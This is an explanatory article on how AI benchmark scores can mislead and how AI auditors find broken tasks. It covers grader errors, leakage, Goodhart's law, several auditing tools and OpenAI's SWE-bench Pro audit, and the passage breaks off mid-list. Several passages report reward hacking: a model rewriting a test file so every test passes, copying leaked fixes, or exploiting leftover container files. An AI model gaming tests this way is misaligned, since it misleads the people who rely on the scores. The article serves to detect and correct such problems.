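# How AI systems find flaws in AI benchmarks, and how benchmark gaming undermines the results

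## What a benchmark score means and how it can go wrong

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. The tasks range from school arithmetic to repairs in real software. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and those scores influence which models people adopt and what researchers work on next. Many benchmarks contain mistakes, such as wrong answers in the key, instructions that omit a requirement, or scoring programs that fail good work or pass bad work. Researchers have begun to use AI models to find these mistakes. The same skills can help a model exploit mistakes in a benchmark it is being tested on, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model did better work.

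### From a task to a percentage

The process is simplest for a mathematics question, such as this invented one in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems: a baker fills 14 boxes with 12 rolls each and sells 95 rolls, so how many are left? The harness, the software that runs the benchmark, sends this text to the model, perhaps with a request to end with only the number. The model writes out some working and ends with 73. The grader, here a few lines of code, extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key. If they match, the attempt passes.

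A coding task has more parts. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists four: the instruction, the environment in which the model works, a reference solution, and the evaluation script that grades the result. Suppose the instruction tells the model to make a program sort its customer records by date. The environment is typically a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system with the program's files and tools installed. The model writes a command, the harness runs it in the container and returns the output, and this repeats until the model stops or runs out of time. The harness then runs the grader, a set of tests that run the changed program on sample records and compare the output with the expected order. The harness can also save the trajectory, the full record of the model's steps, but this kind of grader checks only the final program.

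Each task yields a 1 or a 0, and the score is the average. A model that passes 280 tasks out of 500 gets 56%. The standard error of that score is about two percentage points, so a one-point gap between two models means little. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

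### What the percentage is evidence of

People run GSM8K to find out whether a model can reason through several steps. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports the claim that it can. Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for psychological tests of traits such as personality, which no one can measure directly the way they measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats an AI capability as the same sort of quantity and borrows two checks from psychology. Scores on different tests of one ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should track scores on tests of other abilities less closely (discriminant validity).

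Psychologists have worked out many conditions a test must meet before its score can be read as a measure of an ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) says that AI researchers often skip these conditions and read the benchmark score directly as task performance. The choice of questions alone can make that reading unreliable. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers.

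In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied versions of both psychological checks to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, comparing the order in which each benchmark ranked the models. Rankings from capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as strongly as rankings from benchmarks with the same label. A high "reasoning" score may therefore reflect a general strength that has little to do with reasoning in particular. Rankings from BBQ-accuracy, a measure of social bias, were closer to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias figure in recent commercial releases. Weak agreement between two benchmarks is harder to interpret because, as Desai and colleagues point out, they may define reasoning differently and both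 be sound.

### Broken tasks, leakage and gaming

A benchmark with well-chosen tasks can still produce a misleading score. Many of the problems auditors look for have one of three causes, and each cause needs a different fix.

A broken task has a fault in its instruction, environment, answer key or grader, so passing doesn't reliably depend on the quality of the work. Tu and colleagues describe two broken tasks in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. In one, the instruction specified one data file, but the reference solution read another. In the other, the instruction required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the evaluation script searched for the drugs' ordinary names. A model that followed the instructions would fail both tasks. Several rounds of human review had missed these faults, which the benchmark's creators later confirmed.

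Such faults occur in simpler benchmarks too. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI auditor inspect 168 benchmarks. It flagged a major fault in 14.1% of 5,041 coding tasks and in 13.2% of 3,060 mathematics tasks. People checked only some of the flags, so these rates are estimates. In mathematics, where grading usually means comparing an answer with a key, 65% of the major faults were in the instructions.

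Leakage is a different problem, in which the model has access to the answer even though the task itself may be sound. If the answer leaked before the run, through the training data, this is usually called contamination. For example, if the baker's question was in the training data, the model can reproduce 73 without doing the sum. Bean and colleagues note that benchmarks that reuse older questions run a greater risk of this. If the answer leaks during the run, it is called runtime leakage. In a coding task, the container may hold the project's version history, including the later change in which the original programmers fixed the fault, and a model can find that change and copy it. In both cases the final answer is correct, and inspecting the grader would reveal nothing wrong.

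Gaming a benchmark means raising the score in a way that doesn't require the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A developer might submit dozens of near-identical versions of a model and publish only the luckiest result. A model asked to sort records might instead rewrite the test file so that every test reports success. When the model itself games the benchmark, researchers call it reward hacking.

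Leakage and gaming sometimes overlap. A model that searches the web during a run and finds the benchmark's answers has used a leak, and if the rules forbade searching, it has also gamed the benchmark. The distinction still helps in deciding what to fix. A broken task needs to be rewritten or removed. A leaked task needs to be replaced or run in a more restricted environment. A benchmark that people or models have gamed needs a grader that resists the trick or rules that forbid it.

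### The arithmetic of a faulty grader

A short formula shows how much a grader's errors can matter. Let c be the share of tasks that the model truly solves. Let r be the chance that the grader rejects a correct solution, and g the chance that it passes an incorrect one. Of the solved tasks, the share that passes is 1 − r. Of the unsolved tasks, which make up 1 − c of the total, a share g passes as well. The score S is the sum:

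S = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)g

In one example, a model solves 60% of the tasks, and the grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and passes 5% of incorrect ones. The solved tasks contribute 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 and the unsolved ones 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, for a score of 56%. If the model then finds a weakness in the grader that lets half of its incorrect solutions pass, the unsolved tasks contribute 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, and the score rises to 74% with no gain in ability. The table compares these two cases with two others, all using invented numbers.

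| Case | c | r | g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 56% |
| Same model, half of its wrong solutions pass | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 74% |
| Better model, original grader errors | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 64.5% |
| Perfect model, original grader errors | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 90% |

The model that exploits the grader outranks the one that solves more tasks. A reader who sees a score of 74% and assumes the original error rates still hold will calculate, using c = (S − g)/(1 − r − g), that the model solves 81% of the tasks. The score also becomes less sensitive to real improvement. Each point of improvement adds 1 − r − g points to the score, so a gain of ten points raises it by 8.5 points at the original error rates and by only 4 once g has reached 0.50. If r and g added up to 1, every model would get the same score.

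Wang and colleagues describe the two kinds of grader error as tests that are too narrow, which reject valid alternatives, and tests that are too broad, which accept trivially wrong outputs. In the sorting task, a narrow test might require records with the same date to appear in order of customer number, even though the instruction doesn't include this requirement, which raises r. A broad test might check only that the program prints the right number of lines, which raises g. Estimating r requires carefully examining individual tasks, as in the audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Estimating g requires deliberately attacking the grader, which is the purpose of a tool called BenchJack.

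The formula treats r and g as averages, but real errors cluster in particular tasks, and g depends on the model as much as on the grader. Tests that rarely pass a failed attempt from a model trying to solve the task may pass many from a model that has learned where their gaps are. The formula also cannot detect leakage, because a copied answer is correct and counts towards c. The score then accurately describes the model's output but overstates its ability.

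### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Grader errors do more damage once people start to pursue the score, an effect that economists described long before AI benchmarks existed. Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who originally wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." He wrote this in a paper on British monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies the paper as the first to refer to the law.

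Goodhart had helped to estimate the regularity he had in mind. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that his research at the Bank of England around 1970 had found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this work when it argued for dropping direct limits on bank lending and steering the money supply through interest rates. After the new policy began in 1971, banks started to compete hard for deposits. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, though it held up for a narrower one. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad, where the relationship that failed most emphatically was almost always the one for the central bank's chosen indicator. He put the law in what he later called a "jocular footnote".

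With benchmarks, the regularity is that more capable models tend to score higher, and the pressure comes from everyone who trains, selects or advertises models by their scores. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways such a relationship can fail. It describes a "regulator" who cares about a goal but can observe only a metric. For a benchmark, the regulator is whoever relies on the score, and the goal is ability.

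Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a metric equals the goal plus random error, picking the highest score also tends to favor lucky errors. Suppose a developer tests many versions of a model on 200 tasks and keeps the best. At a true success rate of 60%, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the versions' true abilities also vary by about 3.5 points, and both follow a bell curve, then a version that scores 8 points above average is expected to be only 4 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat because Bayes' rule can correct for it, in this example by halving the apparent lead. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric. Even after the winner's score is corrected, another version may still be better.

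Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a metric into a range where it no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Suppose a mathematics benchmark's answer key is wrong on one problem in ten. Among weak and middling models, a higher score means more problems solved. A model that solves every problem scores 90%, and a model can score higher only by matching some of the key's wrong answers, so one that scores 97% has probably seen the key. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the behaviour changes sharply and earlier data give no sign of the change.

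Causal Goodhart occurs when someone pursues a goal by changing something that is correlated with it but does not cause it. *New paper* (2018), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example that applies directly to benchmarks in which a model grades written answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so the grading model may come to favour length. If a developer then trains a model to write longer answers, its score rises without the answers becoming more informative.

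Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent whose goal differs from the regulator's. The plainest benchmark example is the model that rewrites its own test file. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which the regulator creates the conflicting goal. They name these cases after the possibly legendary story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. A developer who rewards a model in training for every passed test takes a similar risk, even if nobody means harm. The 2022 paper left adversarial Goodhart out of its results, saying that its models were too weak to manipulate their graders, but warned that later models might be able to.

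Only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires someone to game the metric. Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection by score, and causal Goodhart requires only an intervention by the person who relies on the metric. A benchmark would therefore still overstate the ability of its top-ranked models even if no one tried to cheat.

### Why models became plausible auditors

For years people found benchmark faults by hand. Wang and colleagues point to earlier audits of datasets on sentence meaning, which worked because a careful general reader could judge each item. A modern coding task is harder to check because its correctness depends on how the instruction, container, reference solution and tests fit together, and each may look reasonable on its own. The specialists who write such tasks have trouble seeing the gaps. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the curse of knowledge,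 in which specialists fix on their own solution and assume that choices they never wrote down are obvious. Hiring more general annotators doesn't help, because they lack the expertise to notice what is missing.

Meanwhile, models have learned to read code, run tests and check proofs, which covers much of what an audit requires. Wang and colleagues used an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, as their auditor. It opens a task's files from the command line and cites the file behind each finding. Audits can also be cheap. Tu and colleagues report that five models can audit 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for under $15 in total. Their system attaches a confidence score to every finding, but they warn that these scores are not calibrated probabilities, and they leave the verdict to human experts.

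## How to have a model look for broken tasks

A model that audits a benchmark needs each task's files, a definition of a fault and a fixed format for its findings. Auto Benchmark Audit, which Wang and colleagues ran on 168 benchmarks, provides all three. Its prompts are public, so others can copy the procedure. One agent gathers the files for every task, and a second agent reads them and looks for faults.

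### Gathering the files

Benchmarks store their tasks in different ways. In Terminal-Bench 2, which has 89 jobs that a model carries out from the command line, each task is a folder of files. In SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 repairs to real software, each task is an entry in a structured text file. A question-and-answer benchmark may be just a list of questions and answers.

The first agent, called the evidence collector, puts all of these into one format. Given a benchmark's name and web address, it downloads the code, the dataset and, if available, the paper, and works out what counts as a single task and how the grader scores it. It then writes and runs a short Python program that produces a manifest (an inventory of the tasks) and a separate file for each task.

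The task file contains the text of the instruction and the reference answer, and gives the location on disk of larger items such as the tests and the reference solution. It also has a note for the second agent on where to find the task's grading code and which images or documents the task depends on. Errors in this file carry through to the end. For example, an auditor given the wrong scoring script will judge the task against the wrong grader, so it makes sense to check a few of these files by hand before paying for a full audit.

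### Looking for faults

The second agent, the auditor, starts a fresh session for each task. Its prompt requires it to read every listed file before making a claim, and to return an empty list if the evidence doesn't support any claims.

The auditor predicts what five competent developers in the relevant field would produce if they were given the instruction without the tests. If the tests would reject most of their work, the task has a fault. No real developers take part, so the result depends on how well the model predicts what they would do.

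Each fault goes into one of three categories. An instruction fault means the instruction leaves out or misstates something a person needs to know to pass. An environment fault is a conflict between the instruction and the container, such as an instruction to inspect the project's history with a tool the container lacks. An evaluation fault is a wrong answer key or a test that doesn't fairly check what the instruction asked for.

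The auditor also rates severity from 0 to 2:

- **0** means no fault. A very hard task gets a 0 if its instruction is clear, and so does a vague instruction that any specialist would read in the same way.
- **1** is a minor fault. A competent person could work out what the tests want by consulting documentation, for example, but some would choose another reasonable reading and fail.
- **2** is a major fault. The instruction lacks something that no amount of expertise could supply, or the tests check for something else.

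One Terminal-Bench 2 task shows what a complete finding looks like. The model has to run Windows 3.11 inside QEMU, a program that imitates a computer, and set it up so that other programs can send it keystrokes. QEMU offers several ways to do this, but the test checks only one, a connection at the path `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, which the instruction never mentions. The auditor rated this a major instruction fault and cited the relevant passages in the instruction, the test and the reference solution, so a maintainer can check the claim against those three files. It said a competent administrator would have no reason to choose that filename, and suggested either stating the path or letting the test find any QEMU connection. A human reviewer agreed with the finding.

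Wang and colleagues estimated from samples of six benchmarks that auditing costs about $0.60 per task on average, so a benchmark of 500 tasks would cost $200 to $400. At that average, the full audit of 34,285 tasks would have cost around $20,000.

### Auditing with and without recorded runs

The auditor has two modes. In static mode, it reads only the task's instruction, reference answer, tests and scoring code. In trajectory mode, it also reads the record of a model's attempt and the output of the tests. This auditor uses the record to find faults in the task, though an auditor can also read trajectories to check whether a model cheated.

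A recorded run can reveal faults that are hard to see in the files. A web page the task relies on may have changed since someone wrote the tests, or a program may fail without an error message. The paper lists ambiguous metadata and leaked tests among the faults that show up mainly in static mode. Across eight benchmarks, trajectory mode raised the share of tasks found to have a major fault by 8.5 percentage points on average and lowered the share found to have only minor faults by 2.4 points.

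On average, static mode gave a major rating to only 53% of the issues that the auditor rated as major in trajectory mode, with a range of 29% to 63% across benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difference in evidence and regard the overlap as a sign that static mode is robust. But the result could also mean that an auditor without recorded runs misses or underrates nearly half of the major issues it would report with them. Some of the gap may also come from ordinary variation between audits by the same model, which repeating the audit in one mode would help measure.

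In trajectory mode, an auditor that sees a model fail may wrongly blame the task. To test for this, Wang and colleagues compared the major flags with the results of the runs. On most of the benchmarks, trajectory mode flagged tasks the model had passed at a rate comparable to or higher than tasks it had failed, so failure alone doesn't explain the extra flags.

### What the audit found

The main audit used static mode. It found at least one major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

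| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks | Major fault | Minor faults only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Retrieval and search | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
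| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to how complex each task's environment and grading are. A mathematics problem usually has a numerical answer, a simple grader and no container, so fewer things can go wrong. Safety tasks often require judging a long answer, which the benchmark may leave to another model or a scoring guide. Evaluation faults made up 51% of the issues in safety tasks.

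Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because coding tasks have some of the most elaborate environments and the second-lowest rate. Earlier human review may partly explain the low rate. The static audit found major faults in only 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whose creators had already filtered out tasks they considered unreliable. In SWE-bench-Live, another coding benchmark, it found them in 70 of 200.

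A few benchmarks also strongly affect the averages. In the safety group, the auditor found major faults in 197 of 200 tasks from BenchmarkCards and 115 of 116 from PrefCleanBench, but in only 6 of 200 from SAGE-Eval. When the auditor flags nearly every task in a benchmark, the tasks may share one fault, or the rubric may not suit that kind of benchmark. Either way, the 42.2% doesn't mean that 42% of the tasks in a typical safety benchmark are broken. The overall rate of 25.7% also depends on the sampling, since the audit covered 200 of the 1.1 million tasks in one mathematics dataset and all 60 in another.

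### Measuring precision and recall

Some of these findings are wrong, and the auditor missed some real faults. Precision is the share of an auditor's findings that are real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that it finds. Raising one often lowers the other. For example, an auditor that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision. Calculating either requires a list of the real faults, and such lists are rare because the experts who could write them often made the benchmark themselves.

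The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 produced a partial list when they proposed repairs to 22 tasks without having seen the audit. Wang and colleagues set aside four of these, such as requests for more memory, because they didn't involve a fault in the task as the model sees it. They divided the other repairs into 21 separate issues and compared these with 24 findings from a trajectory audit. The auditor had identified the same underlying cause for 14 of them:

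Recall = 14 / 21 = 66.7%

Precision = 14 / 24 = 58.3%

It came close on three more. Counting those as matches raises recall to 81.0% and precision to 70.8%.

The precision figure is a lower bound because the maintainers didn't set out to list every fault, so a finding missing from their list may still be correct. The auditor also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers hadn't touched, seven of them with a major finding. When the researchers checked the 11 findings on those seven tasks by hand, eight were fully correct. The recall figure leaves out any fault that the maintainers missed, and it has a standard error of about ten points because the list contains only 21 issues.

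In a second check, human reviewers examined 56 major findings from the static audit, drawn from 12 benchmarks that AI companies often cite. They fully confirmed 73% of the findings, or 91% if partly correct ones count. They also fully confirmed 92% of 25 major findings from trajectory mode on SWE-bench Verified. The auditor had also flagged both tasks that OpenAI gave as examples of unreliable grading when it stopped using that benchmark.

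The 73% allows a rough correction to the headline rate:

25.7% × 0.73 ≈ 19%

This would mean that about one task in five has a major fault, but the two numbers come from different samples. The 12 benchmarks in the human review include none from medicine or safety, the two domains with the highest rates, so precision in those domains could be much lower. The 73% is also a share of findings, while the 25.7% is a share of tasks. A task with two major findings still counts as faulty if only one is right, and the flagged tasks averaged 1.6 major findings each.

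The correction also leaves out the faults that the auditor missed. To include them, one divides by recall:

True rate = share flagged × precision / recall

Dividing 19% by the recall from Terminal-Bench 2 (0.667) gives about 28%, which is higher than the original figure. That recall came from trajectory mode on a single benchmark, so 28% is no more reliable than 19%. Wrong flags raise the estimate and missed faults lower it, so correcting for only one of them can mislead.

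### The effect on rankings

Wang and colleagues recalculated published scores after removing all the tasks that the trajectory audit had flagged. The average score rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

Removing any group of tasks that models tend to fail will raise scores, even if the tasks are fair but hard, so the rise doesn't prove that the flags were right. Changes in rank are more informative because they show which systems the flagged tasks had affected most. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three stayed in place, but a system from Sonar that uses Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose eight places to seventh, and one from EPAM that uses Claude 4 Sonnet fell eight places to thirteenth.

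Many systems have nearly the same score, so a small difference can move one past several others. These two systems started two points apart, at 74.8% and 76.8%, a difference of ten tasks out of 500. Afterwards they scored 88.0% and 87.5%. With only the major flags removed, scores near the top rose by about five points and most systems moved no more than two places. Under both rules, rankings changed more on Terminal-Bench 2, which has fewer tasks.

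### Cross-checking a task in one prompt

Tu and colleagues' BenchGuard does a similar job more cheaply. It gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the evaluation script and a description of the environment in a single prompt, with line numbers on the code, instead of letting an agent explore the files. A few conventional programs run simple checks alongside the model.

The prompt takes the model through six stages. The model first works out what the task asks for. It then traces the reference solution line by line to see whether it does what the task asks, and traces the evaluation script to see whether it checks for the same thing. Next it looks for details missing from the instruction, ignoring any that a person could discover while working, such as the name of a column in a data file. An unstated choice of method counts as a missing detail. In one bioinformatics task, for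 example, the reference solution adjusted for the patients' sex, although the instruction never mentioned it. The model then checks the environment, and finally removes duplicate findings, treating two as the same fault if one repair would resolve both.

The best evidence for BenchGuard comes from BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks. Independent experts had reviewed 50 of the tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues separated those revisions into 24 issues. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of the 24 exactly. Five models together identified 20, or 83.3%, but they produced 383 findings to read, many of them duplicates, compared with 66 from Opus alone. Counting only the issues that at least three models identified would reduce the reading, but it would also lower recall to 45.8%.

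These figures depend on another model, which judged whether each finding matched a known issue. With three different models as the judge, there were 20, 19 and 17 exact matches out of 24. On ScienceAgentBench, BenchGuard's best single model recovered 10 of 12 confirmed faults, but this is weaker evidence of recall because BenchGuard's own audit had produced the list of faults.

Showing BenchGuard a model's attempt has mixed effects. On ScienceAgentBench, where it received the full program the model wrote, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 58.3% to 83.3%. On BIXBench, where it received only a summary of the attempt, Opus's recall fell from 54.2% to 33.3%.

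Wang and colleagues compared the two systems on BIXBench using the same model, Opus 4.6. Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of the 24 issues with 50.0% precision, and BenchGuard found 13 with 38.7% precision. The two systems had equal recall on ScienceAgentBench. This is weak evidence that letting an agent explore the files works better, because the lead was only two issues and the makers of one of the systems ran the comparison. BenchGuard's Opus audit cost about $0.12 per task.

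### Finding suspect questions from the answers

Another method starts with models' results rather than the text of the questions. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) take a table of which models answered which questions correctly and look for questions on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. That pattern is suspicious because a wrong answer key can produce it. Strong models give the true answer and lose the point, while some weak models happen to give the wrong answer listed in the key.

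The method rests on an assumption that people already make when they report a single average score, namely that the benchmark measures one underlying ability. If the average contains everything the answers reveal about that ability, each question must follow what psychologists call the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. For every question, a more able model is more likely to answer correctly. So across a large and varied group of models, success on one question should never be negatively correlated with success on another.

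Truong and colleagues turn this into three signals:

- **Average tetrachoric correlation** measures how closely success on one question goes with success on each of the others. Tetrachoric correlation is a version of correlation for right-or-wrong data, and it treats each answer as the visible result of a hidden, continuous skill.
- **The scalability coefficient** adds up the question's covariances with all the others and compares the total with what chance would produce.
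- **Item-total correlation** measures how closely success on the question follows the model's overall score.

A low value on any of these measures makes a question suspect, and a negative value contradicts the assumption. Suppose 80 models answer two questions, A and B. Ten get both right, ten get both wrong, 40 get only A right and 20 get only B right. The correlation has the same sign as (both right × both wrong) − (only A right × only B right), which is 10 × 10 − 40 × 20 = −700, so it is negative. If A fits well with the rest of the benchmark and B correlates negatively with most of it, B is the one to check.

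One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, was meant to test whether models avoid negative stereotypes. It used slang to ask for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" meant a woman. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds did better. The method also catches grading errors that can't be seen from the question alone. On a GSM8K problem about the price of popsicles and ice cream, the grader accepted $7 but rejected $7.00.

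For each of nine benchmarks, specialists reviewed the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations, including doctors for the medical questions and a native speaker for the Thai ones. The share of these questions with a real flaw was 84% on one benchmark and lower on the other eight. These rates measure precision only at the top of a ranked list, so they aren't comparable with Auto Benchmark Audit's 73%, which came from a sample of its major findings. In GSM8K, the reviewers also found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision of the benchmark had missed.

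Computing the statistics for 1,000 questions takes about a minute, but it requires results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. They also acknowledge that a benchmark may test several skills, in which case a sound question can correlate negatively with the others. The method can't detect an impossible task, because if every model fails it, the results don't vary and there is no correlation to calculate.

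A low correlation doesn't show what is wrong with a question, so a person or a model still has to read it. In a separate trial, Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 GSM8K questions with the answer key and sample responses. Human reviewers found about 30 of the questions invalid, nearly all because of grading errors, and o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision.

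### Checking multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions have faults of their own. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for three of them, using standards that teachers apply to exams.

To check for contamination, BenchMarker searches the web for the question and its answer, and a model judges whether the same item appears in the results. A match shows that a model could have seen the question in training, but not that it did.

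To check for shortcuts, BenchMarker gives three models the answer choices without the question. If most of them still pick the right answer, they may be exploiting a clue, such as one choice that looks different from the rest, or they may have worked out the question, which takes real knowledge. BenchMarker therefore has them guess the question and flags the item only if the guess differs from the original. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the choices alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts.

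A model checks the writing by applying 19 rules from education research, one at a time. The rules cover flaws such as vague wording, wrong answers that nobody would choose, and questions with more than one right answer.

BenchMarker's judgments agree only moderately with human ones. Balepur and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best models reached 0.44 for contamination, 0.61 for shortcuts and 0.53 for writing errors. The model that scored 0.53 for writing errors scored only 0.33 for them in exams written for students. One researcher produced most of the human labels for the AI benchmarks, and a second checked a sample. Scores at this level are more useful for comparing whole benchmarks than for deciding whether to delete a particular question.

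In an audit of 12 benchmarks, the tool found 47% of TruthfulQA online. It also found at least two writing errors in every sampled question from HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible way to continue a passage. Of the three problems, only writing errors affected rankings. When Balepur and colleagues removed the questions with two or more writing errors, some of the ten models they tested moved by up to two places. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the rankings less.

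The tool can also check whether a repair has caused new problems. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and its creators used a model to write extra wrong answers. BenchMarker found that the share of questions with more than one right answer had risen from 10% to 22%. For one question, about the change in an atomic number, the correct answer was "zero", and the model had added "does not change" as a wrong answer.

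### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on the type of benchmark and the information available about it.

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Benchmark Audit | The benchmark's files, and recorded runs if possible | Findings with evidence and a suggested fix | Costs about $0.60 per task; static mode overlooks faults that appear only in a run |
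| BenchGuard | Each task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment | Findings with line numbers and a suggested fix | High recall takes several models and more reading |
| Response statistics | Right-or-wrong results from 60 to 80 models | A ranked list of suspect questions | Gives no reasons; can't judge questions that all models pass or all fail |
| BenchMarker | Multiple-choice questions and their answers | Labels for contamination, shortcuts and writing errors | Agrees only moderately with people |

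Few models will have results on a new coding or science benchmark, so reading the files is the only option. BenchGuard is a sensible first pass when everything relevant to a task fits in one prompt, and Auto Benchmark Audit suits tasks whose files are large or scattered. For an older benchmark with a long public record of scores, the statistics can narrow thousands of questions to the few dozen that most need a specialist's attention. A multiple-choice benchmark can be checked with both the statistics and BenchMarker, since they detect different problems.

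### What auditors miss and what they wrongly flag

Auditors that compare files are good at spotting contradictions between them, but worse at noticing when a term has several meanings within a field. One BIXBench task required a "frequency ratio" without defining it. The experts who revised the task explained that it meant the proportion of bacterial strain 287. None of BenchGuard's five models noticed the ambiguity, even when Tu and colleagues also gave them a summary of a model's attempt.

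Auditors can also miss tasks that are too easy to pass. On Terminal-Bench 2, Auto Benchmark Audit overlooked a task in which leftover files in the container let a model cheat. The five-developer thought experiment may be part of the reason, because it focuses the auditor on whether competent people would fail rather than on whether anyone could pass by a trick.

When a model wrongly flags a task, its complaint is usually true but doesn't affect the score. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort 272 BIXBench findings that matched none of the experts' revisions. In 112 of them, a model had criticised the grader without showing that the grader would mark any answer wrongly. Another 48 disputed a defensible scientific choice, 44 asked for information that the model being tested would already have, and 44 proposed clarifications that wouldn't change the result. The remaining 24 looked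 like real contradictions and described five distinct problems, including a grader that deleted minus signs.

Some disputed flags are harder to dismiss. In one task from Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and research work with software tools, the model being tested had to give a source for each of 20 AI models and was told to prefer official websites. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, the grader accepted only a link to a copy of the code in a private user's account. Auto Benchmark Audit rated this a major fault because a model that followed the instruction would fail. The human reviewer disagreed, and Wang and colleagues counted the flag as wrong, but their paper doesn't give the reviewer's reasons.

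## How to confirm the flags, correct the benchmark and rescore it

The dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows that an auditor's flag is only a claim. Before changing any scores, someone has to check the flag against the task and decide whether the fault is serious enough to matter. OpenAI did this on a large scale in July 2026, when it audited the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro.

### Checking the flags on SWE-bench Pro

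SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from the recorded history of real software projects. A model receives a description of a new feature and has to add it without breaking the existing program. Hidden tests check the result. In eight months, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company used an automatic filter to read those tasks' instructions and tests, along with some models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and two reviews then each covered all 286.

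In one review, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each task with access to the project's files and a working copy of its environment. They could run the tests, study how models had failed, and read the surrounding code, which often settles what a vague instruction means. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgment.

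In the other review, five experienced software engineers looked at each task. They formed a view from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automatic analysis. They then labelled the fault, rated its severity and sent disagreements for further review.

| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
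| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all tasks with low-coverage tests as the leading fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. It sorts the faults into four types:

- **Overly strict tests** insist on details that the instruction doesn't mention, such as the exact name of a class, and so reject many correct solutions.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out a requirement that the hidden tests check and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer.
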